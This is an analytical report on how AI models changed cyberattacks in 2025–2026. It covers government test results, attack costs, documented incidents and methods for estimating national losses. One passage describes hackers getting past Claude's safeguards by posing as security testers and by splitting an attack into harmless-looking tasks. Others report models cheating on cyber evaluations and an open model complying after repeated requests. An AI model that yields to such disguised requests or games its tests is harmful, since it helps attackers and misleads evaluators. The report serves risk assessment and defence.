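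Unlike "The Last Ones", AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, contains no deliberate weaknesses. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC reviewed the design and did not find a complete route to the goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from the summer, never did.

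The models had to obtain a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research part of the network. They received no guidance beyond this goal. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier networks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429. Engadget reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

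Several conditions made the task easier. A wrongly configured router let the models reach internal machines from the start, though they had no passwords. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* cites AISI's description of this starting point as one of assumed compromise. Help Net Security adds that a Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, and that the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The result is therefore strong evidence about what a model can do after someone has got it inside a network, but weaker evidence about whether it can break in from outside.

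### What an attack costs

Aldasoro and colleagues estimated in July 2026 how much an attacker would pay to use an AI model. They assumed that a full attack would take 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write), which is also the limit AISI set for each attempt on "The Last Ones". At cloud prices, they estimated that an attack using Mythos Preview would cost $5,000 to $10,000, depending on how much of the text the model reads and how much it writes, since writing costs more. Models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 would cost about a fifth as much, and the cheapest models, such as DeepSeek's, would cost $50 to $100 per attack.

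AISI put its own costs for runs of that length much lower, at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The $85 is less than a tenth of what Aldasoro and colleagues' method gives for the similar Opus 4.8. A likely reason is that an agent rereads its earlier work at every step, and providers charge much less for text a model has recently read.

These prices are all per attempt. Dividing each one by the model's success rate gives the price per success, and this changes how the models rank on price.

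| Model | Price per attempt | Source of price | Full takeovers of "The Last Ones" | Price per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | $5,000–10,000 | Aldasoro and colleagues | 3 of 10 | about $17,000–33,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | about $1,000–2,000 | Aldasoro and colleagues | 2 of 10 | about $5,000–10,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | AISI | none | no takeover at any price tested |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | AISI | none | no takeover at any price tested |

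DeepSeek's model saves money only on tasks it can complete. On narrow tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both always solved, it cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. On the simulated network it stalled partway, and cheap repeat attempts don't help a criminal who needs control of the whole network if they all stall at the same step.

A human expert working for 20 hours at an assumed $100 an hour would cost $2,000, far less than the table's price for a takeover by Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview cost five times AISI's $85 for Opus, an attempt would cost about $425 and a takeover about $1,400. In spring 2026, AI may have saved attackers little money per takeover, and its main advantage was that they could rent the skill without finding an expert willing to commit a crime. By December it was clearly saving them money, because GPT-6.2 Astra never failed on a harder network and each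 success cost about $168.

Attackers can also improve their chance of success by spending more on tokens. Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have improved further with more. Willison (2026) reports the software writer Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders must spend more on finding flaws in a system than attackers spend on exploiting them. Under the profit condition, a criminal would spend heavily on attacking a bank but very little on attacking a plumber.

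### What the tests leave out

AISI's simulated networks have no security team to notice the intruder and cut off its access, and no penalty for setting off alarms. Models' ability to stay hidden seems to be improving much more slowly than their ability to break in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores rose from 94 to 100 percent on simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 percent on finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51 to 52 percent on evading detection.

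Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI nevertheless places both Astra models in its "Critical" category for cyber risk. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. The Zero Energy result supports that classification, but the "hardened" network in that case had good settings and automatic protection, with nobody on duty.

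Models also do worse on unfamiliar software. In the ExploitGym test, a model receives evidence of a real vulnerability and has to write a working exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 of the 898 vulnerabilities, or 17 percent, and GPT-5.5 with 120. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 42.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that the model scored 100 percent on another test, ExploitBench, but only 39 percent on a version made from flaws published in the previous three months. An analyst should give more weight to the 39 percent, because attackers profit most from new flaws.

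Scores can mislead in other ways. AISI found cheating by models in all of its cyber evaluations, so solving a task does not always prove that a model has the skill the task was meant to test. The tests also stop once the model controls the network or has the data, so they don't measure whether it could collect a ransom.

In other ways, the tests understate the danger. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who could get an agent past the point where it is stuck. Peter Haigh of the NCSC noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh also expects that defenders could detect such attacks, but detection helps only if someone reacts in time. A small firm with no one watching its network at night is closer to the test conditions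 than a large bank is.

AISI also switched off the safeguards that public users would face. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests of attempts to get around these safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That slows attackers down, but about one request in twelve still gets through, and attackers can make many requests during a long attack.

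### How fast attackers exploit a new flaw

Official reports often state that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. ESRB writes that the time available for repairs is falling from weeks to hours, and Crisanto and colleagues write that the window has narrowed from weeks to minutes. Neither source supports its figure with a measurement. ESRB infers its figure from what the models can do, and Crisanto and colleagues give theirs alongside an industry body's argument for faster patching.

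The best-known measurements come from Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, which calculated that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw in 2018 and 2019, but only five days in 2023. AI can explain little of that fall, because the best models of 2023 could handle only apprentice-level cyber tasks, according to AISI. Attributing the whole change from weeks to hours to AI therefore overstates how much it helps attackers.

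AI can still shorten the five days that remain between a patch's release and an exploit. Comparing the old version of a program with the patched one shows where the flaw was, and a model can make that comparison and write the exploit in hours. How much harm this does depends on how quickly firms install patches. If firms update once a month, on dates spread evenly through the month, about 83 percent are still exposed when an exploit arrives after five days, and nearly all are when it arrives after one hour. Faster exploits therefore add little risk for slow firms and do the most harm to those that patch within two days, because their speed used to protect them.

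Many organisations are slower than that. Crisanto and colleagues cite figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the critical flaws on a US government list, down from 38 percent a year earlier.

Another figure cited in this debate is 29 minutes, the security firm CrowdStrike's average for how long criminals in 2025 took to move from the first machine they entered to another one. The firm calls this 65 percent faster than the year before, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. Companies can use the figure to judge how fast their security teams must react to an intruder, but not how fast they must patch.

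### How far open-weight models lag

AISI matched each open-weight model with an earlier closed model of similar ability, and estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on the narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On the simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The open-weight models AISI tested rarely refused requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro declined some tasks but complied after AISI repeated the request a few times.

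The closed models in these comparisons all predate the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight developers can repeat that jump. Kimi K3's results in July provide partial evidence. It took over "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, only about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. But Mythos Preview had succeeded in three of ten attempts, and its newer version in six. Open-weight developers may thus reach a new ability quickly but take longer to make it reliable.

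OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one of similar ability would appear between March and June 2027, which is consistent with Haigh's forecast for that year.

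## Reading the record of attacks in 2025 and 2026

Analysts have to study real attacks to learn how attackers use AI models, because tests on simulated networks show only what the models can do. Real attacks are hard to interpret because victims seldom see the attacker's tools. In a server's log, a command from an AI agent looks much like one that a person typed, apart from its speed. Some AI-assisted attacks are therefore mistaken for ordinary ones, while press reports attribute other attacks to AI on weak evidence.

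### When to call an attack AI-assisted

Readers can sort the cases by who observed the use of AI, at which stage of the attack it helped, and whether the attack would have succeeded without it.

The best evidence comes from those who have seen the attacker's side, such as the AI company whose model received the instructions, a researcher who has found the attacker's server, or a firm whose decoy machines have recorded an agent at work. A news report that mentions AI is much weaker evidence, but it can be enough to get a case into a database. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents with a summary written by an AI system, links AI to cryptocurrency thefts of more than $600 million. The stated reason for the link is that an article mentioned AI-aided deception, deepfakes and autonomous agents.

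The stage at which AI is involved in an attack matters because an attacker's use of AI and a victim's badly secured AI call for different remedies. AI can also play a role before an attack, when a researcher uses a model to find a flaw that criminals later exploit by hand.

Analysts need to judge whether an attack would have succeeded without AI, both for each break-in and for the whole campaign. Suppose a criminal uses AI agents to break into 100 garden centres that all use the password "garden1". Someone with little skill could have broken into any one of them without AI. But if the criminal could have managed only ten by hand, AI caused the other 90 break-ins.

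### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

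The hackers had built a program that split each attack into small jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. A person entered the target. Claude then mapped the network, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested an exploit, collected passwords, tried them on other machines and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People approved the step from looking for weaknesses to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. The hackers got around Claude's safeguards by claiming to be security professionals testing a client's defences and by giving it small jobs that each looked harmless alone.

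Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in the attacks, not counting preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built the framework and that this was the hardest part. The framework mostly ran free tools that security testers already use. Claude slowed the hackers by reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery, so people had to check its results. Klein thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI.

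Much of the criticism was about the evidence. Anthropic had not published indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as internet addresses and file names) that let other defenders look for the same intruder. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected to this and said existing defences could already detect the techniques. Klein replied that the company had shared the traces privately. Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Daniel Card, a researcher quoted in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, called the announcement a marketing stunt. According to The Stack, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that he was being manipulated by people who wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour established companies. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American model,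 and suggested they had wanted to be seen.

The most useful objection for estimating uplift came from Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber agency CISA. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which standard tools would have done as well. The only account of the AI's work comes from Anthropic, which has a product to sell. Still, its logs recorded thousands of requests, at times several per second, which people could not have typed. A state that can spare ten skilled hackers could probably have carried out the same intrusions. The campaign is therefore good evidence that AI saves skilled labour, but not that it lets attackers break into targets that were previously out of reach.

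### Attackers who left their tools exposed

Independent investigators have documented some later cases. Early in 2026, Amazon's investigators found a server on which a Russian-speaking criminal had left working files open to the public. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the files included AI-generated attack plans, details of victims and the source code of custom tools. Moses reports on Amazon's security blog that the attacker had compromised more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Moses judged in The Hacker News (2026) that AI had let one person or a small group work at a scale that used to require a much larger and more skilled team.

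In October, Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen exposed installations of Cairn, a free program for running AI agents, and could watch hackers use them. *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, describes the busiest of these hackers, who used instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters to direct the agents to attack online shops in four countries. Starting on 25 September, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at over 100. Fagerland estimated that the models cost roughly $5,000.

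That works out to about $4 per attempt, with a success rate of around 8 percent. Under the profit condition, a site was worth attacking if access to it could bring in more than about $50. The true threshold is higher, because the hacker also had to spend time and turn access into money. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* cautions that the cost is an estimate and that it is very difficult to tell which models did the work.

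The agents spent about 23 hours on each site before they broke in or moved on, or about 27,600 hours in all. A person working five times as fast would have needed about three years, so AI caused most of these break-ins.

The known harm is small by comparison. The farm equipment maker Deere saw no sign that the hacker had reached sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja lost control only of a separate product support site. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker had taken, if any. But another hacker Fagerland watched stole a large set of credit card details.

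*Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) cites Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, who says such attacks are becoming more common because models have improved at analysing code and operating other software. The tools are also easy to get. Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon's decoys recorded agents running on ARTEX, another free framework, and captured some of their operating memory. The security firm Arete reports that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use ARTEX, and it tracks about 4,100 internet addresses that may host it. Some may belong to legitimate users, since ARTEX is a tool for testing defences.

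### Black October

Security specialists call October 2026 "Black October" because so many serious incidents came to light that month, though the best-known ones have little else in common. Lake (2026) reports in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* that hackers used AI in some of the month's incidents and that human error caused others.

PHP is the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. On 21 October its maintainers released patches for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a web server. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026) credits the security firm Calif with finding them first. Calif built working exploits in early August using both AI models and human expertise. OpenAI and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, later found the same flaws with AI. According to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites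 at risk* (2026), Wiz used models to turn complicated memory errors into working exploits.

PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years but had not treated it as urgent, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). In Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites* (2026), Calif's chief executive says experts flagged this type of bug decades ago but considered it too hard to exploit.

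Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw tens of thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws within 45 minutes of the announcement, and later millions. One of Amazon's decoys had recorded an attempt four days before the announcement. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying it is still unclear how that attacker learned of the flaws. CISA confirmed on 26 October that attackers were exploiting them.

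Known victims are much harder to find than attempts. In Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly noted a lack of known breaches, though attacks had worked on decoys deliberately made easy to enter. He warned that confirmed breaches usually surface weeks or months later. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, reported that attackers had used PHP2Shell to breach a European government, but then withdrew the claim because it could not confirm how they got in.

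The only documented use of AI in PHP2Shell was by researchers, who used it to find the flaws and prove they could be exploited. Attackers may have used it too, but they didn't need to, because an ordinary script can send a published exploit to a million addresses. Without AI, the flaws would probably have stayed unused for longer. Much of the visible disruption came from owners shutting down their own sites. In the UK, 32 government services went offline, largely as a precaution while staff installed the patch.

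AI played a different part in the theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, which lost about $6.3 billion in one night at the end of October. The previous record was the $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The National (2026) puts losses from all other cryptocurrency hacks in 2026 up to that point at $2.35 billion to $2.68 billion, less than half of Binance's loss.

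Binance at first traced the theft to an engineer's compromised laptop. Its fuller account, summarised in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), describes a campaign lasting months. In June an engineer trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded tampered software. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned about his role and colleagues. In September they lured another employee into a fake recruitment process and got him to download a coding assignment that infected his work computer. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two other engineers' devices. One of these devices had permission to run software on the company's servers, and nine days later the attackers used that access to send out the money.

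Binance is the only source for the part its AI tool played. IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) notes that the FBI blamed North Korea but did not establish precisely how the thieves got in. Mediafax's *FBI acuză hackerii nord-coreeni de furtul a 6,3 miliarde de dolari* (2026) reports that when President Trump was asked about the attribution after the FBI's statement, he answered, "We don't know if it's North Korea".

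The thieves might well have succeeded without the AI tool, because they already controlled an employee's computer and had spent months preparing. The Bybit theft, which the FBI also attributes to North Korea, happened more than a year before any model took over even AISI's undefended test network. The Binance case is better evidence of the danger of badly secured AI inside a company than of the danger of attackers equipped with AI.

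The refrigeration attacks show no sign of AI. Intruders reached supermarket cooling systems that were exposed to the internet and raised the temperature settings, in some cases to 50°C, which ruined the food. French authorities blamed Iranian hacking groups for the first wave, which hit 700 sites in France (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). A second wave in early November reached at least nine European countries. The magazine mentions no use of AI, and *What happened in Black October?* (Wilson, 2026) calls the attack low-tech. Changing a setting on an exposed device takes little skill. Unless new evidence appears, these attacks do not belong in a count of AI-assisted incidents.

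### What 16 firms counted

Individual cases cannot show whether attacks are increasing overall. The broadest evidence is a Reuters survey of 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms, published in The Business Times as *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). Most of the firms reported sharp rises in breaches in October 2026, and many put the increase at 30 to 100 percent. The Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first half of the year.

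The firms did not all count the same thing, however.

| Firm | What it counted | Compared with | Change in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | calls from regular customers | not given | fivefold |
| Sygnia | cyberattacks | October 2025 | threefold |
| Cisco | incidents | 2026 average | more than double |
| Kroll | incident responders' records | October 2025 | up 72% |
| LevelBlue | incident responders' records | October 2025 | up 60% |
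| Rapid7 | incidents | October 2025 | up 41%, severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | incident responders' records | October 2025 | up 27% |
| Sophos | incidents | October 2025 | flat, billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | incidents | October 2025 | flat |

Calls for help can rise much faster than breaches once responders are busy. Suppose attackers breach 100 companies in a normal month, and each victim calls one response firm and gets help. The next month they breach 130. Response firms can take only 110 cases in total, so victims call three firms on average. Breaches have risen by 30 percent, but a report that counts requests would show a near-quadrupling, from 100 to 390, while one that counts completed cases would show a rise of just 10 percent.

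A security firm that gains 40 percent more customers will record about 40 percent more incidents even if each customer is as safe as before. News of PHP2Shell must have led some organisations to ask for checks that found nothing, and better detection tools find intrusions that would once have gone unnoticed. Security firms also benefit when customers are worried, although Reuters did include firms that saw no rise. None of the counts separates attacks that used AI from those that did not.

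These biases do not account for all of the increase. Four of the firms that gave a percentage change from the same month a year earlier reported rises of 27 to 72 percent, and two others reported none. A rise of a few tens of percent is a reasonable working estimate for that October, though zero is possible and any rise should not be attributed entirely to AI. A better survey would follow the same customers in both years, count confirmed breaches per thousand customers and use one definition of a severe incident.

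Rapid7's figures are the most informative about severity. Its vice-president Christiaan Beek said that lower-level intrusions were rising sharply while the number of severe incidents stayed level, and he doubted that hackers using AI were overwhelming defenders. The Sophos figures may be more worrying. If the number of cases stayed flat while billable hours rose by 23 percent, the average case took 23 percent more work, perhaps because the intrusions were harder to clear up.

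### The outages of November 2026

After Black October, people were quick to suspect an attack whenever a large system failed. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Microsoft also said AI had not caused its outage.

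Counting the grounded flights among the year's losses from AI-assisted attacks would have been wrong, and the error could have been larger than all the real losses in the count. AI may still have contributed indirectly, because organisations were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found, and hurried patches can break working systems. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. If that is right, the outage resulted from AI-driven flaw discovery, and its costs belong with those of defence.

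### More attacks, but not clearly worse ones

The cases with the best evidence that attackers used AI are not the ones that did the most known damage.

| Case | Evidence that attackers used AI | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | strong, from Anthropic's logs | a handful of intrusions, with data stolen |
| FortiGate devices, early 2026 | strong, from the attacker's own files | over 600 devices compromised |
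| Online shops, autumn 2026 | strong, from direct observation | over 100 sites breached, losses unknown |
| PHP2Shell | none needed, though AI helped find the flaws | mostly precautionary shutdowns |
| Binance | use of the victim's own AI tool, according to Binance | $6.3 billion stolen, about $2.85 billion of it frozen or intercepted |
| Refrigeration | none | food ruined in several countries |

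The record supports the expectation that cheaper attacks lead to more attacks. One person with $5,000 can now try 1,200 targets, and most incident response firms were busier. The work of extortion may be slowing the growth in losses, since criminals still have to do much of it themselves. Sygnia's chief executive said that when an American company agreed to pay a ransom, the gang replied that it was too busy and would return when it had capacity.

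Wilson found no radical change so far in how much damage hackers can inflict. Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike said in the same article that AI had not produced new attack paths or novel exploits, and that its advantage was that it could apply vast computing power quickly and keep trying. PHP2Shell is a partial exception, because AI helped exploit a type of flaw that experts had dismissed as unusable, though researchers rather than attackers did this first.

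The record is also too short to rule out a rise in severe attacks. Suppose a country suffers an average of two very damaging attacks a year, and AI raises that average to three. If the attacks occur independently, there is still about a 42 percent chance that the next year will bring two or fewer. Such a year would be weak evidence that nothing had changed. Nearly all the attacks described here also happened before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that did best on AISI's hardest network.

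## Estimating the added national loss

The attacks of 2025 and 2026 do not show how much AI has added to any country's losses. An analyst who needs a figure has to estimate it, usually by multiplying four assumed values.

### Four factors that multiply

For one type of attack, the expected yearly loss is

N × A × p × D

N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and D is the average damage from a success. D includes all losses to the victim and others, not only what the criminal collects. Suppose 200 groups each attack 50 companies a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed and each success does $100,000 of damage. The groups make 10,000 attempts, succeed 200 times and cause $20 million of damage.

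AI can raise all four factors. More people can become attackers if a model supplies the skill they lack, and each can make more attempts if agents do the work. A larger share of attempts succeeds if the emails are more convincing or the exploits more reliable. The damage from each success grows if a model quickly finds the files a company can't operate without, or if attackers can attack larger targets.

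Small increases in all four factors produce a large increase in the total loss. If each factor rises by 10 percent, the loss rises by 46 percent, from $20 million to about $29 million in the example. If each rises by slightly less than 5 percent, the loss rises by 20 percent.

The chance of success compounds in the same way, because an attack usually has several steps that must all work. If each of five steps has a 60 percent chance of working, the attack succeeds about 8 percent of the time. Raising each step's chance to 66 percent raises the attack's success rate to 12.5 percent, an increase of about three-fifths. The gain is smaller where attackers already succeed often, since a step that works 95 percent of the time has little room to improve.

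Multiplying the factors can overstate the total if a rise in one lowers another. If the number of attackers doubles but the newcomers succeed only half as often, the loss rises by only 50 percent. Cheaper attempts also lead criminals to smaller firms, where each success does less damage. Multiplying can also understate the total, because a higher chance of success should attract more attackers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) acknowledge leaving this link out of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*.

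### From test scores to probabilities

That paper sets out a method for estimating the four factors from AI test scores. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack. The simplest is invoice fraud by an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000. Others include data theft using bought passwords, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of electricity networks, and espionage by the most capable states.

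The researchers first used crime statistics, past cases and expert review to estimate each factor for attackers without useful AI. They divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attackers' goals, such as getting into a network or gaining higher permissions. In their model, an attack fails if any necessary step fails.

They then linked each factor to one of two tests of AI models. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each test. For each of these tasks, they asked experts to imagine an AI that could reliably do that task and any easier one, but usually failed at harder ones. The experts estimated what each factor would be if attackers had that AI. An expert might estimate that a gang's chance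 of getting into a small company would rise from 20 to 30 percent.

Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed and revised their answers. A Monte Carlo simulation combined the results by drawing a random value for every factor from one expert's ranges, multiplying the values, and repeating this many times with different experts. This produced a range of possible losses, with a probability for each part of the range.

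With the best AI of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and rose most in the amateur's invoice fraud. They were much higher still with an AI that could solve every task in both tests. Losses fell in the espionage scenario and in ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to a belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to a flaw in the estimates. The ranges with AI were often narrower than those without it, which cut off the most expensive outcomes and lowered the average.

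No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The stated reasons were that more attempts raise the risk of arrest and require more infrastructure. Those reasons are hard to reconcile with a case from autumn 2026, in which one hacker's agents targeted more than 1,200 online shops at a cost of about $5,000.

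The weakest step is converting test scores into estimates about real attacks. There are no data on how many more ransomware gangs there would be if an AI could solve a given puzzle, so the number has to be a matter of judgement. In eight of the nine scenarios, an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made these judgements by playing the roles of five security specialists, and a human expert only checked its answers for implausible values. The team approached 43 human experts. Nine agreed to take part, and they estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms.

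In that scenario, the AI's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. When multiplied together, the human estimates implied a much larger increase in losses than the AI's did, in places more than ten times as large. The other eight results may therefore be far too low. The human estimates may also be wrong. One person gave a figure for AI-assisted attacks that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because they overlooked the starting value.

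To test whether reviewers read the baseline figures critically, Murray and colleagues altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three. This gives some confidence in the baseline figures but none in the estimates of what AI adds.

The results are also out of date. The best scores in October 2025 were 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench, and Mythos Preview came out six months later. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The structure is more useful because two analysts who disagree about the total can identify the factor behind their disagreement.

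### How small a rise would matter

An analyst can also start from a worrying amount of damage and work out how much uplift would cause it. Lukosiute and colleagues did this with their worldwide baseline of $500 billion. Adding $100 billion a year would take a 20 percent rise, $10 billion a 2 percent rise, and $1 billion a 0.2 percent rise. Some AI companies treat $100 billion of damage as the point at which a model needs extra safeguards. However, their policies typically concern single disastrous attacks, so millions of small thefts could add up to the same amount without triggering those safeguards.

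All three amounts are within the baseline's margin of error, so nobody could see such a rise directly in the totals. It would be hard to detect even with a good national survey. In the British survey behind the business estimate, about 150 of 2,180 firms had suffered harm. If AI raised that number by 20 percent, the next survey would show about 180, but chance alone would produce a difference that large nearly one time in ten. Costs vary far more than the number of victims, so a 20 percent rise in costs would be even harder to detect.

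A much larger effect would show up in the yearly figures. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and those figures hardly move, something in the model is probably wrong. For smaller effects, Lukosiute and colleagues suggest tracking signs of AI use, such as AI-written code in malicious software, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in the jobs fraud operations need people to do. These signs can show that criminals are adopting AI, but not how much their victims lose as a result.

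### Worms

Surveys of ordinary years provide little information about rare, very costly attacks, so researchers have studied a few kinds separately. One kind uses a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, examined worms that destroy or lock data. They estimate that the two best-known examples, WannaCry and NotPetya, which both struck in 2017, cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively.

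Most attackers lack an "elite exploit", according to Halstead and Righetti, meaning one that spreads without anyone clicking on anything, gives the attacker extensive control and works against very widely used software. The events of 2017 support this view. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked exploits developed by the US National Security Agency, and within two months other attackers had used them in the WannaCry and NotPetya worms.

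Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey security experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, before Mythos Preview existed, and between 17 and 21 people answered each round. Respondents first estimated the risk for 2026 assuming no further progress in AI. They then estimated it again assuming that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop an elite exploit within three months, and that anyone could download the model without safeguards.

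| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing $10 billion or more, with such AI | 41% | 15% |
| Compared with no further AI progress | 3.5 times as high | 3 times as high |
| Expected damage from all such worms, without such AI | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms, with such AI | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The 41 percent applies only if hackers can get such a model. The experts' estimate without such AI works out at about 12 percent, so an analyst who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that hackers can get one would put the overall probability at about 21 percent.

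The survey's dollar figures are less credible than its ratios. Halstead and Righetti themselves call the baseline totals implausible. Only two worms caused at least $1 billion of damage between 2009 and 2025, so the historical average is roughly $1 billion a year, at most a tenth of what the respondents assumed. If AI multiplied that $1 billion by three to five, it would add $2 billion to $4 billion a year worldwide. That falls within the $1 billion to $10 billion a year that Halstead and Righetti estimate with a separate risk model, which combines attackers' ability, their willingness and the likely damage.

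A single worm could do much more damage. WannaCry stopped after seven hours because its code contained an accidental off switch. Halstead and Righetti think worse versions of the 2017 worms could have caused around $100 billion of damage. They put the rough upper limit today at $150 billion because newer systems are harder to infect.

The respondents expected AI to reach the assumed ability in about 2030. Halstead and Righetti now think that date is too late, and they can't rule out that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would already qualify if it were released openly and without safeguards.

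### Blackouts

An attack on electricity supply would need much more than one good exploit to cause $100 billion of damage. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, published in July 2026, estimates that this much damage would take a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

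The study considers attackers who physically damage critical grid equipment and attackers who set off a blackout that spreads across the network, then stop engineers from restoring power. Either approach would require coordinated attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets, using many different skills. For a worm, the main obstacle is writing one exploit, because the worm can then copy itself to millions of similar computers. An AI model that supplies the exploit removes that obstacle, but a grid attack has no single technical obstacle that a model could remove in the same way.

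The states most likely to be able to cause the $100 billion blackout have reason not to do so outside a war, because the victim might retaliate. GovAI therefore considers this scenario a poor reason to adopt costly safeguards aimed at it alone. An AI that enabled unskilled attackers to cause such a blackout would probably pose worse dangers in other areas first.

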